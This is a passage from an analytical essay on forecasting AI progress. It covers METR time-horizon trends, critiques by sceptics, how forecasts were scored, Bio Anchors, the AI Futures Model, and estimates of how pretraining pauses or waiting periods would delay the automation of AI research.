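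A pair of straight lines gave the best predictions, with one line for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. This is still extrapolation, but drawing the lines required knowing which kind of model each point represented.

In a November 2026 note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series begun in 2024, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist divided the points by company and pointed out that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up in 2024, and in Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company's line steepened once, to about twice its earlier slope. Many people attributed the second change to AI agents helping with AI research, but it could be the reasoning-model speed-up reaching Anthropic later. If agents caused it, progress may keep accelerating, whereas a delayed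 reasoning-model speed-up would suggest a one-off change of slope.

### What the line leaves out

In January 2026, METR published a note on the limitations of time horizons, written by one of the original paper's main authors. A four-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. Models fail half their attempts at tasks of that length, and the tasks are tidier than most real work and require no knowledge of a particular company or codebase, so a model with a four-hour horizon cannot necessarily do any given four-hour job.

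The measurements are also imprecise. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Starting from one hour in March, a seven-month doubling time predicts about 2.2 hours for that November, and a four-month doubling time predicts 4. Both are inside the interval, so this measurement alone could not show which trend was right. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score, so errors partly cancel when you compare models. METR therefore trusts the slope more than any single horizon.

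The slope can also be wrong. Most of the longer tasks had no human timings, so their lengths were estimated, and a consistent error in those estimates would distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. There were also too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 in the range that mattered for the leading models at the time, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

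The January note reaffirmed the two results its author considered most important, a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and a one-month horizon in about 2030. The 2030 date now looks too late. A one-month horizon is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours, and at 3.6 months per doubling it would arrive in about September 2027.

### Looking for gears in the trend

A fitted line can't tell you when it will bend. Toby Ord proposed a simple mechanism in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of finishing then halves with every additional stretch of length h:

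P(success) = 2^(−L/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the time horizon as the half-life. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 19 minutes. METR's curve gave 15 minutes, which is fairly close. The formula also implies that a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed 99.9% of the time only on tasks of about five seconds.

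On this account, the time horizon doubles when the failure rate halves. One possible explanation for the repeated halving is that a model fails when it meets a kind of step it hasn't learned, and more training data make such steps rarer. Longer tasks contain more steps, so they give the model more chances to fail. If developers increase the data exponentially and the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of data, the logarithm of the time horizon will follow a straight line. The line should then become less steep when the data grow more slowly, and fields with little data should lag behind.

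METR's results give this some support. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random slips, most of those tasks should have had mixed results. Recovering from mistakes is another gear, since getting better at it would also lengthen the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 had got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of the 31 failed attempts they examined, compared with only 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later model o1.

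The theory is only slightly mechanistic, since the power law is itself a curve fitted to data. Forecasters can use it by tracking how fast training data and practice are growing. *METR Time Horizons* made the related forecast that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing power and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's figures for November 2026 show no slowdown yet.

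### Two sceptics

Some people, including Cole Wyeth, distrusted the line because of what they thought was happening inside language models. But Wyeth also said in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025) that "nobody has a good inside view on deep learning". He thought METR's graph had too few points and that people were reading too much into it. He also thought that important new ideas take at least a month to develop, and perhaps as long as a PhD, so even if the line held, it pointed to human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040.

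Wyeth also objected to the argument that AI would speed up its own development and bend the line upwards. Current research consists largely of trying out engineering improvements, and he didn't believe this would lead to AGI soon. He thought people who expected faster tinkering to produce AGI were assuming what they needed to prove. One commenter replied that the same tinkering had taken about five years to get from machines that couldn't talk to machines that could write programs, so anyone who expected it to stop working had the burden of proof.

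When asked what would change his mind, Wyeth mainly mentioned new insights from AI, but said METR's results holding up would also change it. Both happened, and in 2026 he added a note to the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!" But the post was partly right. He had complained that METR's trend line combined base models, which had stalled at tasks a few minutes long, with reasoning models, which did better by searching for answers. Epoch AI later got its best predictions by using a separate trend line for reasoning models. It is too early to tell whether his range of dates for human-level AI is right.

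Thane Ruthenis had a more definite theory. In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, he argued that language models can solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, along with close variants, but go wrong on tasks far from what they have memorised. He therefore expected current methods to produce useful tools but not AGI. He wasn't certain, but thought the alternatives would look much less likely by the end of 2025.

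Some of his predictions are specific enough to score. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. That was too optimistic: the best score was about 40% at the time and reached 94% by September 2026. He also expected GPT-5 to improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4. That prediction is harder to judge because he was thinking of gains from much larger training runs, and GPT-5 also relied on reasoning.

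Ruthenis's larger predictions did worse. He expected that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, and that AI would not solve mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The solution seems to be right but still awaits formal validation. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Ruthenis had written that if AI did solve mathematics, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

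Ruthenis's claim that reinforcement learning would not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check has held up better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so progress in these fields may be delayed rather than blocked as Ruthenis described.

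In a September 2025 comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he said he was surer than ever that language models would not become AGI, after finding them worse than he had expected at mathematics and coding. He compared them to an enormous flowchart that copies the behaviour of an intelligent being without working like one. He also pointed to Cyc, a decades-long project to enter human knowledge into a computer by hand. Its stock of facts also grew at a steady exponential rate, doubling every six years, but he considered the project doomed. The example is a useful warning about trends in a system's inputs, although METR's trend line measures outputs.

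Ruthenis conceded that a good enough imitation could still be dangerous, and that if METR's trend held beyond one-month tasks, AI might transform the world within the decade. He ended his comment by saying that "gears-level models of this whole thing" still seem important, and linked to Wentworth's *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*. Ruthenis may be right that language models don't work like a general intelligence inside. But different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, and he was wrong to infer from the models' internals how little they would soon be able to do.

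### Scoring the forecasters

Like the sceptics, most forecasters expected too little progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

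Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054.

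Todd was more bullish than most, but he forecast a score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The actual score had reached 94% by September. He also gave only a 7% chance of a major mathematical breakthrough, of the Millennium Prize kind, by the end of 2027. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between that trend and the slower earlier one. He also misjudged how scores grow. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

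Todd's overall verdict is probably a little too harsh. Many of the misses involve mathematics and coding, so they are partly the same surprise counted several times. Forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median survey forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, with a forecast of 62% and a result of 82%.

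Superforecasters are known for starting with base rates, which would tend to make them cautious about anything unprecedented. That may explain part of their error, but Todd's figures don't show how anyone arrived at a forecast, and the public did about as badly without such training. Using base rates is also different from extending a trend, and the two methods could lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a forecaster might consider how often people have wrongly predicted AGI since the 1960s, or instead project the current curve forward.

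The forecasters seem to have extrapolated the trend in time horizons but assumed growth that was too slow. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in March 2025 to three hours by the end of 2026 requires a doubling about every six months. Time horizons actually reached three hours in April 2026, which took a doubling every 3.6 months. The revenue forecast also looks like extrapolation. The AI Futures Project's revenue trend leads to about $82 billion in late 2026, slightly below the superforecasters' figure, although the two may not cover exactly the same companies.

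### A line that broke upwards

Even a long, steady trend can change abruptly. A language model's loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

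Extending the old line would have given a badly wrong forecast of loss, but not necessarily of what models could do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss helps to predict a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two broad indices of AI capability stayed on trend when loss did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work.

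gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong commenter, offers a simpler explanation for the break. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused computing power to draw on. If so, the earlier line was unusually flat, and the new one should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is now finding many of the improvements itself, the loss could keep falling quickly. The published losses fit either explanation, so choosing between them requires information about what OpenAI changed.

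## Forecasting AI with models that have working parts

Extrapolating from past time horizons doesn't explain why they grew, so some forecasters build models that include the causes. The most influential is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It forecasts when AI will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

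### Compute and brains

The causal idea is simple. AI improves as developers train it with more effective compute, and AI of this transformative kind arrives once they have enough. Effective compute is a product:

effective compute = money spent on training × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra extrapolated each factor from past trends. She used biology to guess how much computation AI would need. One of her anchors was the computation that a human brain performs as a person grows up. Another was the computation in all animal brains over evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes. Her estimates for training an artificial network about as powerful as a brain fell between these two and varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan. Her weighted average of the anchors gave a median date of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040.

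The model therefore has a gear, the link from effective compute to ability, but its inputs are trend lines and a guess. The gap it had to cross was about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, closing that gap takes

years = 12 / log₁₀ g

Cotra's inputs implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, which gives 12/0.556, or about 22 years from 2020. Effective compute actually grew about 10.7 times a year, which gives 12/1.029, or about 12 years. (Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after a while.)

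The biological guess, which attracted most of the ridicule, affects the forecast date less than the growth rate does. If the true requirement is a tenth of the guess, the date is 1.8 years earlier at the slower rate and one year earlier at the faster rate.

### The input that was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast using John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, which is impressive given how much companies have since spent on data centres. She had left out the growing length of training runs. Her big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%.

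The growth rates Alexander reports let a reader correct one input at a time. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives a forecast that raw computing power would grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year. It actually grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, which matches the first number by coincidence.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast compute (2.8), forecast algorithms (1.3) | 3.6 | 22 |
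| Actual compute (3.6), forecast algorithms (1.3) | 4.7 | 18 |
| Forecast compute (2.8), actual algorithms (3.0) | 8.3 | 13 |
| Actual compute (3.6), actual algorithms (3.0) | 10.7 | 12 |

Cotra had taken the algorithmic trend mainly from one study of image classifiers, which retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, or improved by a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. If she had kept 1.7, the gap would have closed in 18 years instead of 22. The rest of the error came from the study itself, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard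 tasks than on easy ones.

Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. nostalgebraist noticed this too, but used it only to support a complaint about Moore's Law. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had entered key inputs as single values instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

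In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which AI also speeds up AI research. Its median was 2043, but Epoch AI's figures bring it to 2030. That agrees with many current forecasts, but it doesn't confirm the model, because nobody has built AGI yet. The exercise does show that one badly chosen trend line can spoil a forecast whose causal structure is reasonable.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, thought the structure was wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that operations per second are no better a guide, because evolution and engineers use them so differently. He thought new methods would change how much computation AGI needs, and that nobody could predict those methods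 by extending a curve. He also expected people to find them well before 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the model more for bounding the date of AGI than for pinpointing it. If researchers found a much better method, AGI would come sooner than the model implied, so Yudkowsky's objection was no reason to expect a later date.

Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay argued about whether better algorithms act like extra computing power. Paul Christiano described a test using Fritz, the program that won the world computer chess championship in 1995. A modern program could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning well over a thousandfold, which makes hardware look more important. But if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, software looks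 more important, because practically no amount of computing power would bring the old program up to that standard. A single figure for algorithmic efficiency doesn't capture this difference, which matters most when the target is far beyond what existing methods can do.

Alexander finds that no new method has so far made Cotra's way of measuring progress useless. Reasoning models changed the trend in time horizons in 2024, but he considers the change too small to count as the upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky was still right to expect AGI before 2050, and partly for the right reason. Better methods reduced the computation needed much faster than Cotra assumed, though steadily enough for a fitted rate to describe. Karnofsky's reading has also survived, but an upper bound that is some 20 years too late is not much help to anyone deciding how soon to prepare.

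### Growth that outruns an exponential

The AI Futures Project replaced the biological guess with evidence from AI itself. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the timelines models behind it starts from METR's time horizons and estimates when they will be long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers and works much faster. Unlike a straight-line extrapolation, the model includes AI's help in developing better AI and the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before.

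The second idea rests on a simple argument. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon becomes infinite, and an exponential curve never gets there. The forecasters therefore considered a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes *d* months, *n* doublings take

T = d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As *n* grows, the total approaches 10*d*. With a first doubling of four months, the time horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

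In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. titotal argued that the data didn't support this curve over the alternatives, and that the curve largely determined the answer whatever the starting point. For example, if a superhuman coder is 15 doublings away, an exponential takes 60 months at four months per doubling, and the faster curve takes 32. If today's AI is about a thousand times worse, so that it needs 25 doublings, the exponential takes 100 months but the faster curve takes only 37. A thousandfold difference in current ability therefore moves the faster curve's forecast by only five months, which is odd for a forecast that is meant to be based on current ability.

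Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He accepted some of its points and agreed to change the write-up, but disagreed with titotal about method. That July, Lifland moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

### The AI Futures Model

The project's successor model, from December 2025, separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without them. The pace depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

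With Lifland's settings, the new model predicted the superhuman coder for December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model. Fixing the mechanism changed the forecast more than the new data did. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five extra years to a smaller boost from AI's help with research. The old model had in effect assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and it also had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI would help. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power used by experiments added about another. Updated settings for time horizons and other inputs accounted for the rest.

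The forecasters kept faster-than-exponential growth on theoretical grounds but let users turn it off. With Kokotajlo's settings, turning it off moves the date when AI fully automates coding from 2029 to 2034. If growth is exponential but uses the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date is 2030, which removes most of that delay. Kokotajlo thought the faster trend probably wouldn't last, because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly.

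METR's Thomas Kwa tried a simpler model in February 2026, with only eight parameters. It keeps the feedback from AI to AI research but leaves out research taste and the complete automation of coding. In the model, the share of research work that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research was late 2032, so someone who distrusts the more speculative parts of the AI Futures Model can drop them and still get a date in the early 2030s. But the two forecasts are not independent, because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model.

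### Checking the parts

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon such an AI would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody knows what time horizon is needed, which is a serious weakness in any forecast that depends on it.

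In August the forecasters added a measure with a clearer endpoint, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI's help. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that the target was an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

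The starting value for uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The date moves to about May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2, and to about September 2027 with a value of 4. The forecasters were encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder, but they admitted they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that fitted their existing views. Their own medians still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

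In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given this less than a 4% chance.

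The AI Futures Model could fail in this way because, unlike a trend line, it includes a claim about how much AI contributes to its own development. METR's estimate could count against that claim, much as opening a gearbox can refute a theory of its gears. The forecasters kept the model but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace all human AI researchers was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. They give more weight to METR's report than to any other evidence, so their forecast depends heavily on an estimate that is partly a guess.

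### What a six-week delay does

Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

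Extending a trend line can't settle how much a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Past data give no reason to prefer shifting the whole line by six weeks over leaving it where it is, since the delay changes the process that produced the data. Lucas made the same criticism of economic forecasts. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Model and got a median postponement of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

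The model's treatment of training and research may explain why six weeks shrinks so much. Since August, the AI Futures Project has simulated the leading developer's training run explicitly, because a software improvement takes effect only when somebody trains an AI model that uses it. But while the run waits, people and existing AI models keep finding improvements that the new model can use once training starts. The main loss is that researchers have to rely for a few more weeks on the new model's predecessor, which is nearly as good.

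Making researchers wait before they use each new model has a much larger effect, because every wait weakens the feedback loop. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if it kept this up, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both the 37-day and 126-day delays are more than twice as long as the waits that cause them, because slower research now also means weaker AI researchers later.

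Limiting the research itself has an even larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power for research to make AI more capable. It roughly estimates that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

All these figures are uncertain because they come from a model that November's evidence had just contradicted. The ranking is probably more reliable than the number of days, because it follows from which part of the process each policy slows. Amodei wanted Anthropic's six weeks for security and alignment work, and the model doesn't measure how much of that a company can do in the time, so a delay of two or three days doesn't mean the six weeks were wasted.
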